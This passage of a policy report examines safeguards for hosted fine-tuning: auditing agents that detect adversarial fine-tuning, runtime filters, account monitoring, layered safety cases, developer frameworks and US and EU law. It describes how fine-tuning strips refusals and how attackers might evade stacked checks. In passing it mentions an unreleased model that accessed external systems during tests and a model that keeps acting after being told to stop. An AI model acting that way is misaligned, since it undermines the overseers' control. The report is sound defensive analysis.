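and the host turns away about one acceptable model in eight. To bring that down to 1%, it would have to set each threshold so that an acceptable model failed only about once in 1,300 tests. The real figure would probably be lower than 12%, because categories such as "hate" and "threatening hate" overlap and a model that fails one is likely to fail the other.

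The judge's errors can matter even more. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless answers as harmful. A model that never gave a harmful answer would have a 4% chance of failing each 200-prompt test, and about a 41% chance of failing at least one of the 13 tests. A host therefore needs to measure its judge's error rate before choosing a threshold.

One remedy is to retest any category that a model fails and block the model only if it fails again. In the first example with 13 categories, this would cut mistaken blocks from 12% to about 0.1%. But it would also make bad models more likely to pass, raising the chance from 7% to 13% for the model with an 8% failure rate. Adding the new answers to the old ones and judging the total is better, because the first run's failures still count after a lucky second run. The same applies when a customer resubmits a blocked job with little or no change,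 because a host that ignores the earlier result lets the customer keep trying until the model passes by chance.

### Auditing agents

Some harmful fine-tuned models look fairly safe on a standard set of prompts, and adding more prompts doesn't help if they don't elicit the harmful behavior. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more flexible test, in which a language model investigates each fine-tuning job and chooses which prompts to use.

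Their agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training. They chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. An audit works roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads examples from the customer's training file. It can also request a summary of the whole file, so that a few unusual examples don't escape it.
2. It puts the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compares the answers.
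3. It runs a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or adapts that test to what it has seen in the training data.
4. When it has enough evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains the score.

The group fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight with harmful methods from earlier research and five on data it considered benign. All eight harmful models had got past OpenAI's existing checks. The group ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 of each model with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm when the group set the alarm threshold so that at most 1% or 5% of audits of benign models raised one.

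| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test's low result is a problem for any host that relies on a fixed set of questions. Access to the training data helps most when the agent can use it to design a better test. A host already has that data, so it could do the same.

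The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because the group ran only 100 audits of benign models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows just one false alarm. A second benign model with a high score can raise the threshold needed to stay at 1% and sharply reduce detection. This is probably why detection fell to 4.2% when the agent gained summaries of the file. One false alarm in 100 audits is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 5.4%. The results at a 5% false-alarm rate are steadier and suggest that the fullest set of tools catches a little over half of these attacks.

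Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model trained on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease, because it classified the model's answers as false medical information. A host would want to know about a real loss of safety even if the customer meant no harm. But the group warns that a capable agent can get a harmful answer from an ordinary model, and such an answer is weak evidence about the customer's training.

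In another version, ten agents audited the same job separately, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. With access only to the training data and the two models, the group detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, whereas a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%. False alarms could still occur over 10,000 audits, since this result comes from only 100.

The group concludes that the method needs more work before commercial use. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but attackers would adapt too. The group tried to distract the agent and failed, but thinks a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

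### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Suppose a host audits 10,000 jobs, of which ten are malicious, and the agent performs as it did with all its tools:

malicious jobs detected = 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The host would miss four or five of the malicious jobs. As with the screening of training files, about 19 of every 20 alarms would concern an honest customer, so a person should read the agent's explanation before the host blocks a model. Reviewing about 106 cases is manageable, but if the true false-alarm rate were 5.4%, there would be about 540 false alarms. Deliberately accepting a 5% rate would not be worthwhile, because it would produce about 500 false alarms and still catch only six malicious jobs.

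The simplest useful audit, in which the agent reads the data and questions both models, cost Egler's group about $1, and the fuller audit costs more. One dollar is under 1% of the $120 that the group's average fine-tuning job cost, but it would raise the phone company's bill of less than $2 by more than half. At a 20.3% detection rate, 10,000 of the simplest audits would cost $10,000 and find about two of the ten malicious jobs.

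A host that skipped audits of the cheapest jobs to save money could miss harmful models, because ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Auditing only the jobs that other checks had already blocked would have missed all eight harmful models in this study.

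## Filtering the fine-tuned model in use and testing the safeguards together

A host can still limit the harm from a fine-tuned model that has passed every earlier check, because each request and answer goes through the host's machines. A runtime filter is a separate classifier that checks these requests and answers. The customer's training changes the language model's weights but not the filter's, so the filter keeps working even if the model no longer refuses any request.

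But the filter then has far more to catch. If the model complies with a share c of harmful requests and the filter misses a share m of harmful answers, then

share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer = c × m

In Qi's experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.8% to 88.8%. If a filter missed 10% of those answers, the share of harmful requests whose answers reached the user would rise from 0.18% to 8.9%.

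### Which filters stay on

Microsoft is the clearest about fine-tuned models, saying that it filters requests and answers in real time for both original and fine-tuned models. Its default settings block hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of medium severity or higher. They also cover attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and protected material such as copyrighted text.

Customers can loosen much of this themselves. Microsoft lets any customer change the severity thresholds or turn off the detector for manipulative prompts, and requires approval only for turning the content filters partly or fully off. Its definition of medium-severity violence includes instructions for a violent act that could cause mass harm, so a customer who raised the threshold to high could let some such instructions through without approval. The risk is greater with a fine-tuned model, which may no longer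 refuse to write them. Microsoft could require the default threshold for fine-tuned models and make exceptions for customers such as police forces.

Google Cloud says its fixed filters block material such as child sexual abuse content and personally identifiable information, while customers set the filter thresholds for four other categories of harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters block harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning should therefore leave the filters intact, but it is unclear whether Google applies the same defaults to tuned models.

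OpenAI promised in 2024 to monitor how customers used fine-tuned GPT-4o models. It is unclear whether OpenAI also blocks the models' answers in real time. AWS checks Nova Forge models for abuse while they are in use, but those checks alone do not show which answers AWS blocks.

Microsoft's description of its default filters gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well they work. Microsoft trained and tested the filters for its four main categories in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. The default list has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking, the main subjects of worst-case tests.

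### What one exchange does not reveal

A single request and answer may look harmless even when the customer's purpose is harmful. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Long tasks raise a similar problem. A model may keep acting after the user has told it to stop, and a filter that checks only the latest step may have no record of that instruction.

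Filters are also poorly suited to catching some faults that fine-tuning introduces, such as wrong legal advice and insecure code. A host could look for such faults by also sending a small sample of live requests to the original model and comparing the two models' answers. Large differences would be normal in the customer's field but suspicious elsewhere. The comparison would require the customer's consent, because it uses end users' requests for a second purpose.

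### Monitoring accounts and withdrawing models

Account monitoring looks for patterns over many exchanges. Microsoft's system searches for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the company's terms, then may select a sample of the customer's requests and the model's answers for review. Language models review the sample by default, and people join in when necessary. Microsoft notifies the customer of possible abuse. If the customer does not deal with it, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end access.

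Even a crude rule can add a lot to a filter. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful exchanges at random, and the host suspends a customer after the third blocked one. The average number of harmful answers the customer receives before suspension is

3 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33

Without suspension, the same customer could make 100 attempts and receive about ten harmful answers. The rule does little against someone whose requests the filter consistently misses. It would also be unfair to large customers: if the filter wrongly blocked one harmless exchange in 10,000, a customer with a million exchanges would get about 100 false alarms. A host therefore has to consider how often a customer triggers the filter and what the blocked exchanges have in common.

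A host that is convinced a fine-tuned model is dangerous can stop running it, which it could not do if customers held the weights. The host could switch an honest customer to the original model while it investigates. The phone company's call summaries might lose their fixed layout for a few days, but its product would keep working.

Withdrawing a fine-tuned model does not undo the answers it has already given, and the customer still has the training file. A customer suspended by one host could try another. Microsoft does not share customers' prompts or answers with OpenAI, and the OpenAI models it hosts do not interact with OpenAI's own services, so OpenAI would not see what a customer it had suspended was doing at Microsoft unless the two companies shared information about suspended accounts.

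### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

Looking for patterns over time usually requires a record of past exchanges, which many business customers do not want the host to keep. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store this content after processing a request. Automated checks can still examine each exchange as it happens, but they cannot review earlier ones.

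Anthropic initially prioritized monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic later announced that companies could keep the records on their own servers.

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Automated systems look for misuse across related exchanges, while the content stays in customer-controlled storage. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but not the content. The customer receives the full alert and can share information with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation. As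 an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts an exchange and writes it to the customer's storage when a classifier flags the exchange or the system samples it. The customer must keep it there for 30 days, and OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to the file's location. The article gives 22 September 2026 as the start of the rollout.

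Private Safety Processing does not cover fine-tuning jobs. In its list of data controls, OpenAI marks the part of its service that runs these jobs as ineligible for zero data retention and for a related option in which it stores encrypted records. For these jobs, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and other stored data until the customer deletes it.

Coverage is less certain once the fine-tuned model is in use. Private Safety Processing probably covers calls to it, because customers make them through the same interface as calls to an ordinary model, and that interface is eligible. However, OpenAI does not specifically mention fine-tuned models in its announcement or its list of data controls. This will soon matter little at OpenAI, which retires most of its remaining tunable models in January 2027, but it will still matter to any other host that wants to copy the design.

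The design suits an honest company with one dishonest employee, because the company can read the alert and investigate. It works less well when the customer itself is malicious, since that customer holds the evidence and has no reason to share it. OpenAI could still suspend the account, but its staff would have to decide whether to do so based only on a category and a severity level. Microsoft similarly acknowledges that detection in its own service may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review.

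OpenAI can get around this problem by notifying a zero-retention customer that particular models are no longer eligible for zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the exchanges its classifiers flag and have people read them. A host could apply the same terms from the start to fine-tuned models that raised concerns in earlier checks.

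### Testing the safeguards as a set

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The institute is a UK government body that tests AI models. Its paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, proposes five principles that together form a step-by-step plan for evaluating them. A plan for a fine-tuning service could look like this:

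1. State which harm the safeguards must prevent, and what skills, money and data the malicious customer has.
2. List every safeguard that customer would meet, from data screening to account suspension, and record which ones customers can loosen.
3. Have testers go through the whole service as that customer would. They upload a file, train a model and then ask it for harmful help.
4. Decide in advance what result would close the service, and repeat the tests whenever a model, method or filter changes.

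Testing each safeguard separately is not enough, because several may fail on the same cases. Suppose data screening misses 20% of malicious customers, the test of the finished model misses 30%, and the runtime filter misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%

If the errors overlap as much as possible, every customer the filter misses also gets past the other two checks, and the share is 10%. The table shows both cases and one in between for 1,000 malicious customers.

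| How far the errors overlap | Pass data screening | Also pass the model test | Also pass the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 60 | 6 |
| Partial overlap | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 200 | 200 | 100 |

Each check's error rate is the same in all three rows, so a provider cannot tell from those rates alone whether six customers get through or 100. It is probably too optimistic to assume that the checks fail independently, because they may rely on similar classifiers and a skilled attacker will look for an approach that defeats them all, like the methods that Egler's group tested.

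To measure the overlap between checks, testers should run every check on every case, even after an earlier check has blocked it. This requires a private copy of the service that records blocks without enforcing them. In normal operation, a customer whose file fails screening never reaches the filter, so the provider never learns whether the filter would have caught them too.

The provider also needs many test cases. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.6% would take about 500 failed attempts. The attacks must also differ, because 500 variations on one attack reveal little about whether a different kind would succeed.

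### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example for safeguards against misuse, which is meant to help turn test results into decisions. A provider whose model is too weak to do serious harm can argue from inability instead. For a more capable model, a simple case might go as follows, with invented numbers:

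- The provider will accept at most one malicious customer a year getting past all its safeguards.
- It expects 50 malicious customers a year, each making one attempt.
- Its tests of the whole service show that 0.6% of attempts succeed.
- It therefore expects 50 × 0.006 = 0.3 successes a year, which is below the limit.

With the partial overlap in the table, the same calculation gives three successes a year, so the argument fails. The provider would then have to improve a check, narrow the permitted range or keep the model closed to fine-tuning.

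The assumption that each customer makes only one attempt also needs support. If 6% of attempts succeed and a customer can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Suspending accounts helps only if the host can stop the same person from opening new ones, so the safety case also depends on identity checks.

The number of malicious customers is even harder to establish, because a provider can count only those it catches. If it caught 47 in a year and its safeguards missed 6%, there were about 47/0.94 = 50, and three got through. If the safeguards missed half, another 47 got through. A low number of detections is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the provider has measured the miss rate separately.

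The case also has to match the settings customers use. In the partial-overlap example, the filter stops 60 of the 120 malicious customers who pass the other checks. If the host let all 120 switch the filter off, the success rate would double to 12%. The provider should calculate the risk separately for customers with weaker filters and consider it before approving those settings.

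## What developers' safety frameworks and US state laws say about fine-tuned versions

Most of the tests and checks described so far are voluntary, so outsiders have to judge a provider partly by its promises. The main public promises are in developers' safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's framework names fine-tuning as a possible reason to reassess a model, but Anthropic's does not. Neither company makes a specific promise about the models that customers fine-tune. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but lets them decide much of what it contains.

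### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of ability OpenAI tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

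OpenAI promises to test roughly what a malicious user could get out of a model, using the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. It says the effort should depend on how much access users will have, and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Customers of a hosted service can fine-tune a model without having its weights, so by OpenAI's principle, tests of a tunable model should include fine-tuning. The wording doesn't require this, however.

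Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the update for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see a new version (Fortune, 2025). He was probably referring to versions that OpenAI trains for its own tests, not to customers' models. The first version of the framework, from 2023, listed fine-tuning as one way to bring out more of a model's abilities, which is known as elicitation. The 2025 change log describes the new approach to elicitation as more detailed and does not mention a smaller role for fine-tuning, so Adler's criticism had some merit.

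OpenAI's framework is clearer about opening a model to customers. It lists "enabling finetuning", alongside releasing the weights, as a change that can bring an existing model back under the framework. This happens only if the change makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable" and there is a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and the company's leadership makes the final deployment decision.

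A model that scored far below High even after specialist training would probably need no new assessment. A model at High might need one, because its safeguards report may depend partly on refusals that a customer can remove. OpenAI would then have to argue that monitoring will catch malicious users in time or that only trustworthy customers have access, which are the other two arguments it lists. It says it can vary "fine-tuning access", among other things, from one customer to another.

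OpenAI also has a rule for derived models, but only for those "that we distill, fine-tune, or quantize". (Distilling trains a model on another model's outputs, and quantizing stores the weights less precisely to save memory.) If the parent model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Extending this rule to customers' models would be risky. OpenAI knows what it taught its own models, but the test it runs after a customer's fine-tuning job checks for prohibited content and would not reveal a new skill in, say, virology.

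This wording may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to OpenAI's Astra model, which was then close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. The reported reasons for the rewrite concern OpenAI's control of its own models, so there is no particular reason to expect new commitments on versions fine-tuned by customers.

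### OpenAI's framework for regulators

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework applies to models that those laws cover, which depends partly on how much computation was used to train them. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary and has no computing threshold, so it can still cover an older or smaller tunable model that the new framework does not.

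The legal document doesn't specifically address customer fine-tuning, but two of its commitments could apply. OpenAI promises that when it accepts a risk, it will record "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might fail. Opening the model to fine-tuning is an obvious example. For models that EU law covers, OpenAI may also have to update its safety report if their capabilities change materially "through further post-training". OpenAI doesn't specify who has to do that training. It probably meant its own updates, but the wording could also cover fine-tuning by a customer.

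### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains no rule on customer fine-tuning. Its references to modified models concern unauthorised changes, such as an attacker altering stolen weights, so they don't cover customers who have permission to fine-tune.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had firmer rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original tied capability levels to specific safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring a fixed amount of computation for elicitation and instead required elicitation to match the efforts of likely attackers. An attacker with access to a fine-tuning service would presumably use it, so that rule seemed to call for fine-tuning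 in the tests. In the current version Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating risks but does not prescribe the methods.

Its main commitment now is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on "all publicly deployed models". That includes a base model on general sale, but a customer's private version would not normally be called "publicly deployed". Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. Opening an old model such as Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning would not trigger that requirement.

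Two other provisions could matter more. Anthropic promises to follow the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. If it let customers fine-tune a recent Claude model and they could then remove refusals that the report relied on, it should disclose the change. Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that people will not become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm through "product surfaces". A fine-tuning service is arguably one of these, so the argument should cover it. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

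The table compares the three documents.

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must capability tests include fine-tuning? | Given as an example only for models whose weights OpenAI will release | No mention | No mention |
| Does offering fine-tuning trigger a new assessment? | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply and a threshold is within reach | No mention | No mention, but Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to safeguards |
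| Do commitments cover customers' fine-tuned models? | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Who is responsible when another company hosts the service? | No mention | Names the responsible OpenAI companies, but no outside hosts | An Anthropic officer reviews major deployment partnerships |

### When another company hosts the service

The gap in the last row matters most for GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry. The Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys such a model externally. Microsoft now sells reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't. If OpenAI had enabled this fine-tuning on its own platform, the framework would have given it a clear reason to ask whether the earlier safeguards report still applied. The framework doesn't say whether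 the same is true when a partner enables it.

The two companies may have settled this in a contract. Microsoft's approval process for GPT-5 customers would support a safety argument based on trust, and its abuse monitoring would support one based on monitoring. But Microsoft's default filters have no separate category for biological weapons, and it is unclear whether Microsoft adds one for fine-tuned versions of GPT-5. An outsider therefore can't tell whether anyone has made a complete safety argument for those versions.

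Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to addressing outside hosts. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. That should include an agreement for Amazon to offer fine-tuning of Claude. The policy does not require such a contract to provide Anthropic with test results or to make the host keep particular filters running.

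OpenAI's legal document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code of practice. This does not determine which checks OpenAI can leave to Microsoft. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also have safety frameworks. A customer or auditor judging their services should ask the same four questions, and should also ask Microsoft and Amazon whether their commitments cover other developers' models that they host.

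### What system cards disclosed

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini reports tests of helpful-only versions, which broadly matches the wording of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later opened o4-mini to reinforcement fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether it reassessed the model then. The framework's capability and safeguards reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI promises public information only for "major deployments". OpenAI can therefore reassess a model for fine-tuning, or decide that no reassessment is necessary, without telling the public.

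Anthropic's fine-tuning test on Claude 3 Opus went beyond what its current policy explicitly requires. AWS warns customers about customised versions of Nova 2 Lite but leaves them to work out which safety results still hold.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025, the day before the date on its current Preparedness Framework. It later sold fine-tuning for the whole GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. It later added that the model offered no new ways of interacting and was less intelligent than o3, which had a card. Critics, including Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improvements over earlier models made a safety report more important.

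OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for basic dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model would probably stay below High if o3 did so with its refusals removed. It is much less convincing for a model that customers can retrain. The o3 results are little evidence of how easily GPT-4.1 loses its refusals or learns bad behavior, and GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers about half the time after Betley's group trained it on insecure code. Providers are also willing to open a model to fine-tuning because it is less capable than their newest one, so a rule that exempts less capable models from system cards will tend to exempt the ones customers can change.

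### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for the developers it covers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the report on a new model.

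Under this law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, says that a frontier developer is whoever trained such a model or began training it, and that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

Customers of a hosted service will not become frontier developers by accident, because a developer must itself have used enough computation to reach the threshold. Three passes over Microsoft's largest permitted file took about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations in the earlier example with a 100-billion-parameter model. The customer would need

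10²⁶ / (2.3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 430,000

such jobs to reach the threshold, at a cost of about $4 billion at OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o.

SB 53 is less clear about when a customer's changes create duties for the original developer. It requires a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Making a model available for modification counts as deploying it, so a developer that launches a new frontier model only through a fine-tuning service must still publish a report on it. The phone company's model for summarising calls is very unlikely to count as a substantially modified version, but a model whose refusals a customer has removed might count if the developer then makes it available. The law has no specific test for this, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide.

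Many tunable models may fall outside these rules. Small models such as Claude 3 Haiku were probably trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 all came out before the law took effect. On a plain reading, opening an existing model to fine-tuning does not by itself create a new or substantially modified version. The duty to report incidents is more likely to matter. If a customer's version of a frontier model contributed to a catastrophe, the original developer might have to report it, regardless of who did the last round of training.

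An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care over "covered model derivatives", which included some fine-tuned copies made by other people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and convened experts to advise on a new approach. SB 53 itself concentrates on what developers disclose about their own models and has no comparable duty for derivatives. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so lawmakers will have regular chances to reconsider whether to cover derivatives.

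Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to such documents where the law requires more. The compliance framework is therefore the place to start when checking Anthropic's legal commitments on modified models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

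The bill that the legislature first passed combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, at a lower cost threshold of $5 million. An ordinary customer fine-tuning job meets neither test, and the amended law places its main duties on large developers, so it is unlikely to regulate customers of hosted fine-tuning directly. As in California, it is harder to determine when a developer has to treat a modified model as a new one.

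GovAI notes that both state laws build on companies' voluntary frameworks. That may help explain why neither law fills the gap on models that customers fine-tune. The frameworks mainly cover models the companies train and release themselves, and the laws have much the same focus.

### Whether frameworks should name customers' versions

There is a practical case for relying on general safeguards alone for customers' models. Customers have made hundreds of thousands of them, mostly for harmless tasks such as sorting messages, and no advisory group could review a report on each one. Runtime filters and account monitoring can cover all of them at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this broad approach, grouping safeguards by whether a model is in research, internal use or external use.

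A host can also withdraw a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 update, argues that misuse in biology and cybersecurity seems "relatively low-stakes" when a developer can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large. This argument is persuasive for repeated fraud or hacking but weaker for biological weapons, since a single set of good instructions could be enough.

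One reason to name customers' versions explicitly is that fine-tuning can remove a safeguard that the original assessment relied on. Readers can't tell from a general promise to use "appropriate safeguards" whether the provider has allowed for that. The problem is greatest when two companies share the work, because each can reasonably assume that the other has done the test.

SB 53 is another reason to put such a commitment in writing. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish under it, and ZwillGen notes that the law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A promise to test tunable models would therefore have legal force if a developer put it in its California framework, so cautious lawyers have a reason to leave it out.

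A framework could avoid requiring an assessment of every fine-tuned model by making commitments about the fine-tuning service as a whole. The provider would promise to run a worst-case test before opening a base model to fine-tuning, repeat it whenever it permitted a wider range of fine-tuning, and publish a summary of the result. Its contract with any outside host would specify who screens the data, tests the finished models and runs the filters. For most providers this would mean a few assessments a year.

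## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives most duties for a model to its "provider", so responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends on who that is. A customer of a hosted service almost never becomes the provider of the model it has tuned, because the European Commission's threshold is far more computation than an ordinary fine-tuning job uses. The original provider probably stays responsible, but neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle this. Customers still have duties for the products they build on the model.

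### Models, systems and providers

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, GPT-4.1 is a model, and a phone company's call-summarising tool that uses a tuned version of it is a system.

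Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Selling access online counts as placing it on the market. The Act gives duties for models only to providers, although it gives duties for systems to others as well, including deployers, who use a system in their work. A customer that is not the provider of its fine-tuned model therefore has no duties for the model itself.

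Two of the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, deal with fine-tuning. *Recital 97* recognises that developers can fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Recital 109 limits the duties that follow from a modification to the modification itself. Neither specifies how much change makes a new model. The European Commission tried to fill that gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

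### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider, and not acting on its behalf, who changes a general-purpose model. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.) The indicative sign of such a change is

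computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

Customers of closed models often don't know the second number. If they cannot reasonably find or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- ⅓ × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk
- ⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations for any other general-purpose model

The table compares these thresholds with four jobs on the earlier hypothetical model, which has 100 billion active parameters. The last row assumes one pass over as much text as the legal software company Harvey used for its custom model.

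| Job | Operations | Falls short of 3.3 × 10²⁴ by a factor of | Falls short of 3.3 × 10²² by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, five passes | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 220 million | 2.2 million |
| Fifty call summaries, three passes | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 74 million | 740,000 |
| Microsoft's largest file, three passes | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 14,000 | 140 |
| 10 billion tokens, one pass | 6 × 10²¹ | 560 | 5.6 |

At OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o, reaching the higher threshold with jobs of the largest size would cost about $140 million. Reaching the lower one would cost about $1.4 million, which a large company could afford. But the lower threshold is a fallback, and it can be much stricter than the actual criterion, which is a third of the computation used to train the original model. If a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third is 2 × 10²⁴, or 60 times the fallback. A customer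 that can estimate the original computation may therefore be able to use much more computation for fine-tuning before reaching its limit than one that cannot.

Customers may also struggle to estimate how much computation their fine-tuning uses. The usual formula needs the number of active parameters, which sellers of closed models rarely publish, so the host would have to supply it. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. It excludes computation spent on testing a model or failed experiments. For models with systemic risk, it includes computation used to generate private training data, even data that the developer discards. By the same reasoning, the answers a model generates during reinforcement fine-tuning would probably count, though the Commission doesn't mention them.

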